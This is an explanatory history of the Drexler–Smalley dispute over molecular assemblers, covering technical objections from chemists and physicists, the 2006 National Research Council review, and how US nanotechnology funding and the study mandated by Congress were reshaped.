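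Smalley was right about the public, though. The children had heard about free-roaming replicators, an idea that came from *Engines of Creation*. Giving up that version of the technology does not remove the danger. Foresight Institute argues that dangerous replicators would require a deliberate effort with little practical motive, but it also says that any sufficiently capable manufacturing technology could be used to build them, and that weapons are the likelier threat. Smalley's reassurance depended on assemblers being impossible. If they were only difficult, the children would have needed to know who might build them and why, which neither man explained in the magazine. The inventor Ray Kurzweil, a supporter of Drexler, similarly argued in *The Drexler-Smalley debate on molecular assembly* that denying both the promise and the danger would eventually backfire. He expected molecular assembly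 to be helping against poverty and disease by the 2020s.

### Letters from readers

In January 2004 *Chemical & Engineering News* published readers' letters about the exchange, and another followed on 17 May. According to Drexler, some of the writers suggested that thermodynamic limits might rule out precise molecular manufacturing. In a letter the magazine printed on 28 June under the title "Nanotech challenge", he replied that the same argument would rule out crystals and living things. The full letter is in Foresight Institute's *Drexler challenges opponents of nanotechnology*.

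Drexler's answer is correct. Thermodynamics does imply that a large object at room temperature will contain some misplaced atoms, because disorder is more probable than perfect order. But misplaced atoms are rarer when it takes more energy to create them, and in a strongly bonded solid it takes a lot. Crystals grow with few enough defects to make computer chips, and cells use energy to find and repair errors. *Nanosystems* did not require perfection either.

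He also invited opponents of molecular assemblers to criticise the published literature in specific terms. If his arguments were faulty, he wrote, such a discussion would settle the matter, and if no opponents came forward, the magazine might print an article on progress in modelling mechanosynthesis. Freitas and Merkle suggested that organic chemists might be about as useful in judging this kind of engineering as an explosives expert was in judging the atomic bomb, and quoted Admiral William Leahy, who told President Truman in 1945 that the bomb would never go off. The comparison makes their case look stronger than it is, because Leahy's experience of explosives had little to do with nuclear fission, while the dispute over mechanosynthesis was largely about which reactions occur when two molecules meet, which chemists study.

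In the same letter, Drexler reported that he had heard of scientists who endorsed Smalley's conclusion, but of none who would endorse the argument that controlled synthesis needs water. He meant this as a point against Smalley, and it does count against the argument about water. It also suggests that chemists who doubted molecular assemblers had reasons independent of Smalley's.

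## Objections from other chemists and physicists, 1995–2006

Smalley was the most famous scientist to reject molecular assemblers, but others had done so before him, and several later critics gave better reasons.

### The dismissals of 1995 and 1996

In April 1995 the British chemist David Jones reviewed Ed Regis's *Nano*, a popular book about Drexler and his followers, in *Nature*. He argued that single atoms of the elements useful for building are very reactive at room temperature, so they would combine with air, water, each other or the assembler itself before it could put them in place. He also asked how an assembler would know where each atom was, how it would find its way from its stores to the building site, and where it would get the power to do this and run its computer. He called nanotechnology an exhibit in a freak show of over-optimistic forecasting, and thought nobody needed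 to take it seriously until its advocates had answers.

These were fair questions about Regis's book, but Drexler had dealt with most of them three years earlier in *Nanosystems*. His tools work in a vacuum and never carry loose atoms, and his conveyors and fixed arms don't need to navigate. The question about power was better, since Drexler had given only the outline of a motor.

Another reviewer of *Nano* complained that the inventions Regis offered as evidence work on quite different principles from an assembler. In Times Higher Education's *Drexler*, this reviewer compared the programme to David Jones's Daedalus column in *Nature*, which exaggerated real scientific principles for fun.

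*Waiting for Breakthroughs* (1996), a six-page story in *Scientific American* by the journalist Gary Stix, attacked Drexler at greater length. Stix quoted David Jones on the reactivity of single atoms, but much of the story was about Drexler's style and the people around him. According to a reader's letter that Foresight Institute published, Stix likened people at the institute's conference to acolytes and Drexler to Mr. Peabody, a time-travelling cartoon dog. He ended by comparing nanotechnology to cargo cult science, Richard Feynman's name for work that copies the outward forms of research without its substance.

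Merkle published a rebuttal on the web, and Feynman's son Carl wrote to *Scientific American* to protest its use of his father's name. Three of the four letters the magazine printed that August were critical of the story. In April 1997 an article on its website described NASA simulations of molecular gears and called such parts "certainly plausible". Foresight Institute's *Foresight Debate with Scientific American* presents the exchange as a victory for the institute, but the simulations only showed how the gears might behave once made.

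López (2004), in *Bridging the Gaps*, treats Stix's article as an attempt to draw a line between science and science fiction, which sociologists call boundary work. On this reading, the quarrel was over what should count as research. Drexler extrapolated from theory and computer models, while his critics considered experiments the mark of good science. A programme without experiments does deserve less confidence than one with them, but comparing Drexler to a cartoon dog doesn't identify an error in his calculations.

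Leading scientists were willing to engage with nanotechnology. MIT Technology Review's *Moses of the Nanoworld* (1999) describes a Foresight conference in November 1998 at which Steven Chu, who had just won a Nobel Prize for manipulating atoms, gave the keynote. The article discusses whether the new science would leave Drexler behind.

### George Whitesides and the living cell

In the September 2001 issue of *Scientific American*, which also carried Smalley's article, the Harvard chemist George Whitesides argued that people who wanted nanomachines would get much further by studying and adapting biological ones than by designing mechanical ones from nothing. The ribosome and the motor that drives a bacterium's tail are tens of nanometres across, and a whole cell gathers its own materials, converts energy, stores the instructions for its construction and copies itself. A free-standing assembler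 would need a source of power, a store of information and a way to put strongly reactive atoms where they belonged, and he thought the proposal took solutions to these problems for granted. Foresight Institute's *Special issue of Scientific American devoted to nanotech* reproduces the passage in which he called the assembler "more appealing as metaphor than as reality". He expected any self-replicating structures that did appear to be chemical systems about as complex as primitive bacteria.

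Whitesides has a stronger argument than Smalley against the free-roaming replicator. A machine that feeds itself in the wild has to do roughly what a bacterium does, and biologists know how much chemistry that takes. It has less force against a nanofactory, which doesn't have to feed itself.

Drexler and the seven colleagues who had answered Smalley with him also wrote *Many Future Nanomachines*, a rebuttal to Whitesides. Zyvex, a company that hoped to build assemblers, recommended that visitors to Zyvex Labs' page *Scientific American (September 2001)* read the rebuttal instead of the magazine. One of the eight, J. Storrs Hall, gave a good reply to the argument from biology in 2005. He said that cats don't have wheels and fish don't have propellers, but bacteria do have propellers, and the enzyme ATP synthase, which makes the cell's fuel, has a motor that turns a shaft. Evolution produced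 this kind of machinery only at the scale where Drexler wanted to use it, and Hall inferred that mechanical engineering works particularly well there.

### Richard Jones's physical objections

Richard Jones, a physicist at the University of Sheffield, disagreed with Hall's inference. He thought cells prove that sophisticated nanoscale machines are possible, but that the machines in cells work on different principles from gearboxes. He made this case in his book *Soft Machines* (2004) and at a public debate in Nottingham in August 2005 with Hall and David Forrest, the president of the Institute for Molecular Manufacturing. *Nanotechnology Perceptions* published the transcript (2005). That December, Jones posted *Six challenges for molecular nanotechnology* on his blog, Soft Machines, listing problems and the research he thought each one needed.

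One objection was Brownian motion, the constant jostling of small objects by the molecules around them. In ordinary machinery a force produces an acceleration, as Newton's laws require. For a tiny object in water, drag overwhelms inertia, and the motion follows the Langevin equation, which in this case reduces to

γ*v* = *F* + random force

Here *v* is the object's speed, *F* is the steady push on it, and γ measures the drag. A submarine 100 nanometres across, a popular picture of a medical nanorobot, would come to a halt in about half a nanosecond if its engine stopped. Collisions with water molecules would turn it in a new direction in less than half a millisecond, so it could hardly steer.

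Cells make use of this jostling. The proteins in muscle change shape because water molecules hit them, and random collisions bring together proteins whose surfaces match. ATP synthase converts energy with more than 95 per cent efficiency. Richard Jones acknowledged that Drexler knew all about Brownian motion, but said that Drexler tried to design around it with stiff materials, whereas cells had evolved to use it.

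Forrest replied by describing a device from *Nanosystems*, a wheel with pockets shaped to fit one kind of molecule. The pockets fill on the liquid side, and the wheel turns and delivers the molecules to a conveyor on the inside, where machinery controls their position and orientation. After that, the molecules vibrate but don't wander randomly. This is a good answer for a sealed factory but not for the submarine. Richard Jones had himself limited his claim to watery environments at about room temperature.

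Vibration is a problem inside the factory too. Richard Jones accepted Drexler's calculation that a stiff arm can keep its tip within an atom's width of the target, but doubted that this was enough for a whole machine to work. Simulations of molecular gears hold the supports in place, but real supports would wobble too. Flexibility adds up along a chain of parts. Ten parts in a row, each with a stiffness of 10 newtons per metre, have a combined stiffness of only 1 newton per metre. At that stiffness, the end strays by a full carbon–carbon bond length 1.7 per cent of the time.

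Merkle had already answered a similar complaint from the chemist Martin Moskovits in a reply published by Foresight Institute, citing the chapters of *Nanosystems* on thermal noise and his own designs for positioning devices. Those sources deal with the arm, but Richard Jones wanted simulations of a fairly complex mechanism in which both the moving parts and their mountings shook.

He also objected that surface forces are very strong at this scale, so things that touch tend to stick. Sticking already ruins many tiny silicon machines as engineers shrink them towards the nanoscale. Two flat diamond faces a third of a nanometre apart attract each other with very roughly half a billionth of a newton per square nanometre. Pulling apart two faces ten nanometres square would take some fifty billionths of a newton, about fifty times the push of the molecular arm described earlier. But sliding one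 face off the other takes only about one billionth if friction is low, so a designer has some way around the problem.

Supporters of molecular nanotechnology replied that sticking would not be a problem for surfaces with every atom in place and no stray molecules between them. Richard Jones called this an article of faith. When a member of the Nottingham audience asked about the forces that make surfaces stick, Hall said that his simulations included them. Jones answered that the simulations added up the attraction between pairs of atoms, which is not a very good approximation.

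His objection about rearranging surfaces was more serious, because it concerned whether the parts could exist at all. Atoms at the surface of a solid have no neighbours on one side, so their unused bonds tend to join up with each other and the surface settles into a different pattern from the interior, a change called reconstruction. Drexler's followers designed their gears with software that treats a structure as stable if every atom has the right number of bonds and no bond is badly distorted. Their gears had many strained bonds and were mostly surface, and experimenters had found that some small diamond clusters are most stable with a coat of graphite-like carbon. A gear that turned partly to graphite would no longer fit the gear next to it.

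Drexler's main protection against this was to cap the diamond with hydrogen, which uses up the spare bonds. That helps a finished part, but during construction the machine has to strip hydrogen from each site before adding carbon. Freitas and Merkle acknowledge the problem in *Remaining Technical Challenges for Achieving Positional Diamondoid Molecular Manufacturing and Diamondoid Nanofactories*, where they ask whether small parts rearrange, whether restoring the hydrogen would reverse the change, and how much strain matters. They also agree with Richard Jones that only quantum-chemical calculations can settle whether a part is stable.

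He was also concerned about friction. Nanoscale machines would have a lot of sliding surface for their volume and would run at very high power, so even a little friction could overheat them, making unstable parts more likely to rearrange. Where he could compare the friction estimates in *Nanosystems* with detailed simulations of sliding diamond, the estimates were much too low.

Hall replied that designers could now simulate each device directly. He said it was easy to design one that would overheat in milliseconds, but apparently also possible to keep a machine's motion from turning into random vibration, with efficiencies well over 99 per cent. Forrest added that experimenters had measured very low friction between nested carbon nanotubes, which are hollow cylinders of carbon. These measurements are better evidence than Hall's figures, which came from models. When the physicist Peter Feibelman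 said from the audience that the approximate force calculations behind such models are typically terrible, Hall largely agreed. He was developing a better set, but would not trust his life to it until experiments had checked it.

Richard Jones thought stray molecules were a worse threat than friction between clean surfaces. A single oxygen molecule trapped between moving parts can start reactions that damage them. A factory therefore needs a nearly perfect vacuum, but it must also take in raw materials and send out products, and Jones said such openings cause most of the trouble in laboratory vacuum systems. A reader of his blog suggested a filter that meets the "six sigma" standard, usually taken to mean about three errors per million. With that filter, the raw material for a kilogram of diamond, brought in as two-carbon molecules, would still carry in almost 10^20 unwanted molecules. Three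 such filters in series might cut this to about a billion if each worked independently. The problem may be solvable, but solving it requires an actual design for a rigid filter, and *Nanosystems* had only a sketch.

That was typical of the difference between simulating a part and making one. The motor in *Nanosystems* picks up electric charge by tunnelling, in which electrons jump a tiny gap. The current changes so steeply with distance that the gap must stay almost constant while the parts shake. Drexler had not specified the materials, and Richard Jones expected metals to cause further problems because their surfaces are unstable. He asked for a design that showed the position of every atom. He was even more doubtful that Drexler's protein machines could build the second generation of rigid machines, since the two need incompatible environments and design methods.

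At Nottingham, when someone asked whether any known chemistry could build things atom by atom, Hall cited a 2005 paper by Damian Allis and Drexler on a tool for placing carbon. He called it fairly preliminary but said nobody had found an obstacle that would stop the programme, and that the main problem was how few people were working on it. Richard Jones wrote in the comments on his list that hardly any scientists applied for money to do this work because very few thought it had the remotest chance of succeeding. He said that if he had to referee a $50 million proposal to develop molecular nanotechnology, he would reject it, but would award $2 million for preliminary studies and ask the applicants to return in two years.

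Jones repeated some of his criticisms in *IEEE Spectrum* in June 2008. Freitas and Merkle's *Research challenges for the diamondoid mechanosynthesis path to advanced nanotechnology* (2008) called several of them "well-known research challenges, not showstoppers". Jones replied in *Natural complexity, engineering simplicity* that whether a problem was a showstopper was a matter of opinion until the show had started. Neither side had a calculation that settled the question, but the unanswered problems counted more heavily against Drexler's supporters because they were claiming that the machines would work.

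### Philip Moriarty and Chris Phoenix, 2004–2005

Philip Moriarty, a physicist at the University of Nottingham, moved single molecules with scanning probe microscopes, so he read the proposals as someone who might have to carry them out. Chris Phoenix was director of research at the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology, a group that expected nanofactories soon and wanted governments to prepare. His *Design of a Primitive Nanofactory* (2003) described a factory of many small fabricators that could duplicate itself. After hearing about Moriarty's criticisms at a public event, Phoenix asked him to expand on them. Moriarty replied in late 2004 with an eight-page letter, which Richard Jones introduced in *Is mechanosynthesis feasible?* on Soft Machines. By the end of January 2005, Moriarty and Phoenix had exchanged 56 pages.

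Moriarty concentrated on a proposal by Freitas for making the first tool. Chemists would place a small molecule carrying a pair of carbon atoms on a surface, grow diamond around it from a hot gas, and lift them off together. The diamond was supposed to grow into an upside-down pyramid that a microscope could hold, with the carbon pair at its point. Moriarty argued that the crystal would probably not grow in that shape. Phoenix pointed out that Freitas also had a simpler method, pressing a broken microscope tip onto the molecule and letting it stick. But Freitas had said this would make an inferior tool, with poor control over the position and number of molecules attached.

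Moriarty most wanted a proof of principle, beginning with the simplest step in *Nanosystems*, in which a tool pulls a single hydrogen atom off a surface by mechanical force alone. Nobody had done this. Experimenters had removed hydrogen atoms with the electric field or current of a microscope, but Moriarty refused to count this as mechanosynthesis, which requires a chosen molecule at the tip to remove the atom. He then outlined seven steps for adding carbon to diamond, including stripping hydrogen from a site, exchanging that tool for one loaded with carbon, and finding exactly the same site again. He thought it was hopelessly optimistic to expect even a basic version of this within the five years some advocates had in mind.

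He also worried about reliability. In simulations, the tool for placing carbon pairs succeeded about 20 per cent of the time. At that rate, ten placements in a row would succeed about once in ten million attempts, unless the machine could detect and undo its failures.

Their exchange also produced a better version of the fat fingers objection, one about a specific reaction and two real tools rather than Smalley's crowd of fingers around one atom. The reaction, drawn in *Nanosystems*, needs two tools to approach the same spot at right angles, with one weakening a bond while the other removes the hydrogen. Moriarty said that even tips with a radius of one nanometre would be too wide. The geometry supports him. Two round tips of that size touch while their ends are still about 0.7 nanometres apart, and the reaction needs them within a few tenths of a nanometre. Hal Finney objected on the blog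 that Drexler was describing mature technology and had never claimed that present-day tips could do this, and that a narrower support would solve the problem. Moriarty answered that the way atoms arrange themselves at surfaces will always limit the shape of a tip. Neither of them had a design for the narrower support.

The largest disagreement was over how general the method could be. Phoenix argued that if one reaction failed, engineers could try another, and that they could design the factory without knowing every detail of the chemistry. Moriarty replied that each failure leaves fewer materials to choose from. A suitable material needs surfaces with almost no spare bonds, atoms that stay where the tool puts them, and strong bonds that point in definite directions. The Foresight Institute later published the opposing view that if a material can exist, it is unclear why molecular machines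 could not make it. But a stable material may still have no reliable sequence of steps for building it.

Drexler, whose comments Phoenix had passed on, complained that attributing a "universal assembler" to him was a straw man. Moriarty quoted the section of *Engines of Creation* headed "Universal Assemblers", where Drexler had written that assemblers would use almost any of the reactive molecules chemists use. Moriarty was right about the 1986 book, though Drexler had narrowed his designs by 1992.

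Despite their disagreements, both correspondents welcomed Freitas's proposal because it was detailed enough to criticise. Moriarty wrote on Soft Machines that he believed a limited number of mechanosynthetic steps would be possible on a suitable surface, such as hydrogen-capped diamond or silicon. Jobes, Ma and colleagues (2026) later reported placing pairs of carbon atoms on hydrogen-capped silicon. In his introduction to the Nottingham transcript, Moriarty (2005) called computer-controlled chemistry with single atoms and molecules "an inspiring yet demonstrably valid concept", but described claims that it could make virtually anything as fundamentally flawed.

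Phoenix conceded several points during the correspondence but later wrote that he had probably done so too easily, because he had treated it as a joint exploration while Moriarty was trying to win. Moriarty and Freitas agreed to keep discussing the experiments privately and to submit any important result to a journal, whether it supported or undermined mechanosynthesis. Moriarty insisted that this did not mean he endorsed molecular manufacturing. He said that reading *Nanosystems* more closely had made him more sceptical of the larger programme, and that one successful cycle in the laboratory would not lead to a factory.

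### The National Research Council's review of 2006

The US National Research Council, which advises the government on science, came closest to giving Drexler the independent review he had asked Smalley to support. In the 2003 law that put the NNI on a permanent footing, Congress ordered a study of whether "molecular self-assembly" was technically feasible for manufacturing materials and devices at the molecular scale. Chemists already made materials by self-assembly, so the question was easy if read literally, and the council's committee also considered what it called site-specific chemistry for large-scale manufacturing, which meant Drexler's programme. It published its findings in *A Matter of Size* (2006), its general review of the NNI.

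The committee heard from advocates as well as mainstream scientists. Phoenix (2005) says he presented an earlier version of *Developing Molecular Manufacturing* to the committee in February 2005, at its request. *Nanosystems* was the main technical case it had to judge. The committee found that the arguments rested on accepted science but were hard to evaluate because many of the key ideas had not been demonstrated experimentally.

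*A Matter of Size*, the National Research Council's 2006 review of the National Nanotechnology Initiative, concluded that theorists could calculate how a molecular manufacturing system might perform, but that nobody could yet reliably predict the range of reactions, error rates, speeds and energy efficiency it would eventually reach. Nor could anyone confidently predict how perfect or complex its products might be, or which research would lead to such a system. The report recommended funding investigators who could produce experimental demonstrations that connected with the theoretical models and guided the long-term vision.

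This is a much weaker judgement than Smalley's. The committee reported no physical law that forbids assemblers and no flaw that redesign could not remove. It treated Drexler's figure of one positioning error in 10^15 operations as an untested calculation that might be roughly right or wrong by many orders of magnitude. It supported neither Smalley's promise to the schoolchildren that no such machine would ever exist nor the forecast that a well-funded programme could build a nanofactory within a decade.

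The committee also asked advocates to identify research that biochemists were not already doing, define the basic experiments on which the longer-term goals depended, and propose demonstrations that would be useful in themselves. Freitas and Merkle presented their list of technical challenges as a direct response. They appealed to experimentalists to try, among other things, using mechanical force alone to remove a hydrogen atom, place a pair of carbon atoms, and carry out two successive reactions at or near the same site.

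## How nanotechnology was redefined and funded, 2000–2013

By 2006, when the National Research Council published its review, the US government was spending about a billion dollars a year on nanotechnology. Hardly any of it went towards the machines Drexler had described, because "nanotechnology" had come to mean something much broader.

### From a method to a size

In *Engines of Creation*, nanotechnology meant making things with molecular machines that put reactive molecules where a designer wants them. The NNI instead defined it by size, as the understanding and control of matter between about 1 and 100 nanometres, where materials often behave differently than they do in bulk. Tiny semiconductor grains, for instance, glow in different colours depending on their size. The definition also covers the titanium dioxide grains in sunscreen, although a grain 50 nanometres across contains roughly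 six million atoms whose positions nobody has chosen.

The definition would also have covered Drexler's gears, but a laboratory could now do nanotechnology without making progress toward an assembler.

Drexler never had sole claim to the word "nanotechnology". Richard Jones (2011), in *What has nanotechnology taught us about contemporary technoscience?*, points out that the British government started a programme with the word in its name in 1988. But Drexler's writing made the word famous, and the NNI's promoters borrowed some of its appeal. They launched the initiative with a public brochure called *Nanotechnology: Shaping the World Atom by Atom*, and gave the ultimate goal as "unprecedented control over the material world".

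The National Science Foundation started its first programme for nanoscale research in 1991, with about $6 million. In 1998 the government set up a group of agencies to plan something larger, and in 2000 President Clinton announced the National Nanotechnology Initiative (NNI). Bennett and Sarewitz (2005), in *Too Little, Too Late?*, put the NNI's funding at $270 million at the start and $961 million by 2004. The House Committee on Science, in its report on the *Nanotechnology Research and Development Act of 2003*, counted ten participating agencies and gave the White House's requests as $464 million for fiscal year 2001 and $849 million for 2004.

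Most of this money supported existing fields, such as surface physics, the chemistry of fine powders, and materials science. Richard Jones describes a bargain in which fields that already had products, such as coatings, gained some glamour from being called nanotechnology, while fields that had mostly promises, such as single-molecule electronics, gained some credibility from those products.

Scientists also had an incentive to relabel their work. Bennett and Sarewitz counted scientific papers with the prefix "nano" in the title and found 378 in 1990, 1,677 in 1991 and 23,015 in 2003. They attribute the 1991 jump mainly to federal funding, but a $6 million programme that began that year could hardly have produced 1,300 extra papers within months. A change in the database may explain part of the jump. Funding better explains the later growth, and they add that new instruments were making new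 kinds of research possible.

In *Small, but Determined*, Mody (2004) called nanotechnology a "community of communities" whose members had great difficulty agreeing on what the word meant. Defining the field by a range of sizes was practical because it let physicists, chemists, biologists and engineers share a budget without agreeing on a goal.

### Bill Joy's essay and the fear of a backlash

Joy published "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us" in *Wired* in April 2000, months after the NNI's unveiling. He argued that robots, engineered organisms and nanobots share a danger that earlier weapons lacked, because they can copy themselves. Drexler had written a chapter on the same danger but thought people could manage it, while Joy thought it was uncontrollable. Joy called for "relinquishment", meaning that people should stop pursuing certain kinds of knowledge.

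Joy had helped to design much of the world's computing infrastructure, so journalists could not easily dismiss him as a crank. Bennett and Sarewitz found 183 mentions of nanotechnology in the popular press in 1999, 423 in 2000 and more than 1,750 in 2003. The launch of the NNI and Michael Crichton's bestselling novel *Prey* (2002), about a swarm of predatory nanomachines, account for some of that increase.

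Some people who wanted the research to continue, including Smalley, answered Joy that self-replicating machines were impossible, so there was nothing to relinquish. Others, including Christine Peterson of the Foresight Institute, said that nobody could stop the research and that society would have to learn to handle the results.

Bennett and Sarewitz suggest why so many scientists preferred Smalley's answer. If machines could replicate out of control, they argue, there would be a strong case for giving up some research. In their account, scientists could not accept that, so they had to declare such replication impossible. Bennett and Sarewitz admit that they are speculating. The reasoning they attribute to scientists also has a gap, since Drexler believed such machines were possible but concluded that responsible countries should do the research before others did.

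The dates give their suggestion some support. In 1997 Smalley thought a good enough tip might solve the problem, and he wrote "never" only after Joy's essay. But David Jones had rejected assemblers in *Nature* five years before the NNI existed, and Whitesides, Richard Jones and Moriarty gave reasons that had nothing to do with public alarm. Fear for the funding better explains why Smalley became so absolute than why chemists doubted assemblers in the first place.

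Politicians also worried about public opinion. In the House debate of May 2003, printed in the Congressional Record, Representative Ralph Hall of Texas warned that public distrust had already damaged nuclear power, genetically modified food and stem cell therapies. He thought some fears about nanotechnology were science fiction, but he took the health effects of very small particles seriously. He proposed studying the risks openly, saying that telling the public "Trust us, it is safe" would not work again.

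In *From Feynman to Funding* (2004), Drexler wrote that the leaders of a "funding coalition" had tried to narrow the meaning of "nanotechnology" to exclude the vision that had inspired it, because they feared that public concern about the dangers might interfere with research money. In his letters to Smalley, he called the belief that molecular manufacturing was infeasible a dangerous illusion. If assemblers are possible, a country that denies it will not prepare for their misuse. This risk is a good reason to find out whether assemblers are possible, but it is not evidence that they are. Drexler and his allies also had an interest in the outcome, since they wanted the government to fund their kind of research.

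In Britain, Prince Charles raised the alarm about the risks of nanotechnology. The government asked the Royal Society and the Royal Academy of Engineering to investigate, and they published *Nanoscience and nanotechnologies: opportunities and uncertainties* in 2004. Their working group included philosophers, social scientists and members of campaigning organisations as well as eminent scientists. It reported seeing no evidence in the peer-reviewed literature that self-replicating nanoscale machines were possible, and it concentrated on the possible toxicity of manufactured particles. It also asked for a public debate early enough to influence decisions. According to Soft Machines' *Nanotechnology in the UK*, many people found the government's response in early 2005 disappointing.

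The British working group had dealt with gray goo only in passing and had many other concerns. Richard Jones notes that nanoparticles and carbon nanotubes had also raised fears. Ruling out Drexler's machines could not protect the field from public concern, because some of that concern was about products already on sale.

### How Congress changed the study

Drexler's allies hoped Congress would order an independent study of molecular manufacturing, and for most of 2003 it seemed likely to. On 9 April, Peterson told the House Committee on Science that technical experts should study whether molecular manufacturing was feasible. On 1 May the committee adopted an amendment by Representative David Wu that added such a study to its nanotechnology bill. The House passed the bill on 7 May by 405 to 19.

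The Senate was working on its own bill, which, according to the American Institute of Physics, set up two new research centres in place of the House bill's two studies, one on manufacturing and one on safety. The Senate passed a combined text on 18 November and the House followed two days later. President George W. Bush signed it on 3 December, two days after the date of the *Chemical & Engineering News* issue with the letters. The new law included both the centres and the studies, but the wording of the manufacturing study had changed. The table compares the House's *Nanotechnology Research and Development Act of 2003* with the final *21st Century Nanotechnology Research and Development Act* (2003).

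| | House bill, May 2003 | Final Act, December 2003 |
|---|---|---|
| Title of the study | Molecular manufacturing | Molecular self-assembly |
| What reviewers had to judge | Whether it is feasible to manufacture materials and devices at the molecular scale | Whether molecular self-assembly is a feasible way to do so |
| Other tasks | Describe the state of the technology, the main barriers and the relevant research; reach a consensus on feasibility if possible | None |
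| If the answer was yes | Estimate when commercial production might begin and recommend a research agenda | None |
| Topics of the safety study | Self-replicating machines, their release into nature, the distribution of molecular manufacturing, and others | The same list without molecular manufacturing |

Chemists already used self-assembly, in which molecules join without a machine placing them. Tim Harper and Paul Holister, who wrote a newsletter for the consultancy Cientifica, compared the new study to testing whether a sharp knife can sharpen a stick. Foresight Institute's *TNT Weekly deletion of MNT study from nano bill is a farce* quotes their first guess that politicians had confused self-assembly with molecular assemblers.

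The NanoBusiness Alliance, a trade association for nanotechnology companies, had asked the staff of Senator John McCain to take the study out, one of its officials admitted to a reporter, according to an early 2004 report in The New Atlantis. McCain had charge of the Senate bill and co-sponsored an amendment to it in November 2003. The Alliance's president, Mark Modzelewski, ridiculed the idea that a "devious cabal" had removed the study. In a remark that Foresight Institute's *NanoBusiness Alliance spokesman attacks MNT* quotes from *US News*, he said that neither legitimate scientists nor, in the end, Congress had any interest in "Drexler's futuristic sci-fi notions".

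Modzelewski's account of Congress is hard to believe, because a House committee had added the study and the House had passed the bill containing it. The Alliance did lobby against the study, and the negotiators dropped it. Their reason is less certain, since none of them explained the decision publicly.

The resulting law oddly asked for advice on guidelines for self-replicating machines and their release into nature, but not on whether anyone could build them. The National Research Council's committee considered Drexler's programme anyway, so the change did not make the feasibility study useless, contrary to the view in The New Atlantis. However, no one had to estimate a date or propose a detailed research agenda.

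According to The New Atlantis, lawmakers funded nanotechnology because they believed in Drexler's version of it. Some did talk that way, including Representative Michael Burgess of Texas, who spoke of moving "from an age of miniaturization to an age of self-replication". But Sherwood Boehlert, the chief sponsor of the House bill, told the House about sensors, lighter building materials, cancer treatments and a possible trillion-dollar market, none of which required an assembler.

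The Act also required the programme to consider the use of nanotechnology in developing "artificial intelligence which exceeds human capacity". Bennett and Sarewitz trace this phrase to the concerns of a single member of Congress. Science bills usually pass without debate only if nobody objects, so the drafters had reason to accommodate individual members. Representative Brad Sherman had proposed the House version of the clause. He and a colleague also tried to reserve at least 5 per cent of the programme's funding for research on social and ethical questions, but the committee rejected this. Bennett and Sarewitz put spending on such research at under 0.4 per cent of the total.

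The Act authorised about $3.7 billion over four years for nanoscale research in general at five agencies, with the annual amount rising above $1 billion in 2008. Some years later, The New Atlantis complained that none of the federal money had gone to the kind of nanotechnology Drexler proposed, or even to the exploratory experiments the National Research Council had recommended.

The lawyer Lawrence Lessig blamed politics. In a July 2004 *Wired* column, described in Foresight Institute's *Lawrence Lessig on efforts to stamp out MNT research*, he wrote about efforts to keep molecular manufacturing proposals from being considered for NNI funding. Lessig was an adviser to the Foresight Institute, so he was not neutral. Richard Jones's explanation, that hardly any scientists applied because they thought the work had no chance, could also be true, since a researcher who expects reviewers to reject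 a proposal has little reason to write one.

### Four explanations of the dispute

Kaplan and Radin (2011), in *Bounding an emerging technology*, study the letters in *Chemical & Engineering News* as boundary work. They give the magazine a large part in drawing the boundary, alongside Drexler and Smalley. They call it "para-scientific" because it has close ties to the scientific journals but also serves readers outside them. On their account, such publications simplified a complicated set of uncertainties into two irreconcilable positions.

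The magazine's editors sharpened a division that Drexler and Smalley had already made. They framed the exchange as a choice between possible and impossible, though it involved several separate questions. Smalley had already written "never" in 2001, and Drexler had sent his open letter to journalists months before the magazine printed it. Kaplan and Radin also think such publications influenced policy. The December 2003 issue cannot have influenced the Act, because both houses of Congress had already passed it. *Scientific American*'s 2001 special issue is a likelier example.

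The philosopher Otávio Bueno argued in *The Drexler–Smalley Debate on Nanotechnology* (2004) that the two men disagreed about the field's goals, methods and theories, and even about what an assembler was. He called this incommensurability, the historian Thomas Kuhn's term for when rival groups lack shared standards for comparing their views. The term fits parts of the letters well, such as the confusion over enzymes.

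But Moriarty and Phoenix understood each other's claims in their correspondence, and both accepted that those claims should be tested by experiments and quantum-chemical calculations. The 2003 letters were short, public and angry, which explains much of the misunderstanding without invoking incommensurability.

*Two Cultures of Nanotechnology?* (2004), by the historian of chemistry Bernadette Bensaude-Vincent, traces the disagreement to different ideas of what a machine is. She contrasts Drexler's machines, which consist of rigid parts that do what a designer specifies, with the chemists' picture of molecules that assemble themselves and work through their interactions. Both sides cited the living cell as proof of what is possible, but each saw its own kind of machine in it. This is the best explanation of why the ribosome didn't settle the dispute. Drexler could cite it as a programmable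 machine that puts molecules together in a chosen order, while a chemist could point out that it is flexible and depends on water and random motion.

The two cultures partly overlap, because Drexler's first generation of machines was also to consist of self-assembling proteins. They diverge with his second generation, stiff machines in a vacuum, which also had the weakest technical case.

Richard Jones puts less weight on the two men. He describes nanotechnology as a "socio-political project" that came less from scientists than from political and cultural forces, which imposed it on them. In the United States and Britain, large corporate laboratories such as Bell Labs had shrunk since the 1980s. Governments looked to universities instead for patents and new companies, and investors wanted something to follow biotechnology and the internet. The fields that received the money were well established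 before the NNI and had their own leaders and aims, so Jones rejects the popular story that ordinary scientists took the word "nanotechnology" from Drexler and used the funding to make stain-resistant trousers.

This is the best explanation of where the money went, though Jones says his observations come from personal involvement, not systematic study. It does not explain why the feasibility study disappeared, which required particular people to make a particular request. Although Jones is a critic of Drexler, he thinks it is a serious mistake to leave Drexler out of the history of nanotechnology, and he says the details of Drexler's technical work have gone largely unexamined. If so, the fact that few scientists worked on assemblers is weak evidence that anyone had refuted the idea.

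### Drexler's own revisions

In June 2004 Drexler and Phoenix published *Safe Exponential Manufacturing* in the journal *Nanotechnology*, arguing that molecular manufacturing does not need free-roaming replicators. According to the press release, *Nanotechnology pioneer slays 'grey goo' myths* (2004), a runaway replicator would have to carry complete instructions for copying itself, move about, and turn living matter into raw material. A robot arm in a factory does none of this, and if removed from the factory it would be inert, like a light bulb out of its socket.

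"Safe Exponential Manufacturing" still relies on exponential growth. The factory described earlier, which makes a kilogram of diamond in an hour, needs more than 10^16 arms. If each arm helps to build another, a single arm can become that many in 54 doublings. At Drexler's 1986 rate of 1,000 seconds per doubling, this takes 15 hours. The process is safer because the machines depend on outside control and supplies, so the growth stops when the operator cuts these off.

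The paper corrects *Engines of Creation*, but it only clarifies a change Drexler had already made in *Nanosystems* in 1992. The press release describes self-replication as unnecessary "contrary to previous understanding", which was largely Drexler's own. He was slow to explain the change in a form that non-specialists would notice, and by 2004 the old picture had reached Joy, Crichton and the Houston schoolchildren.

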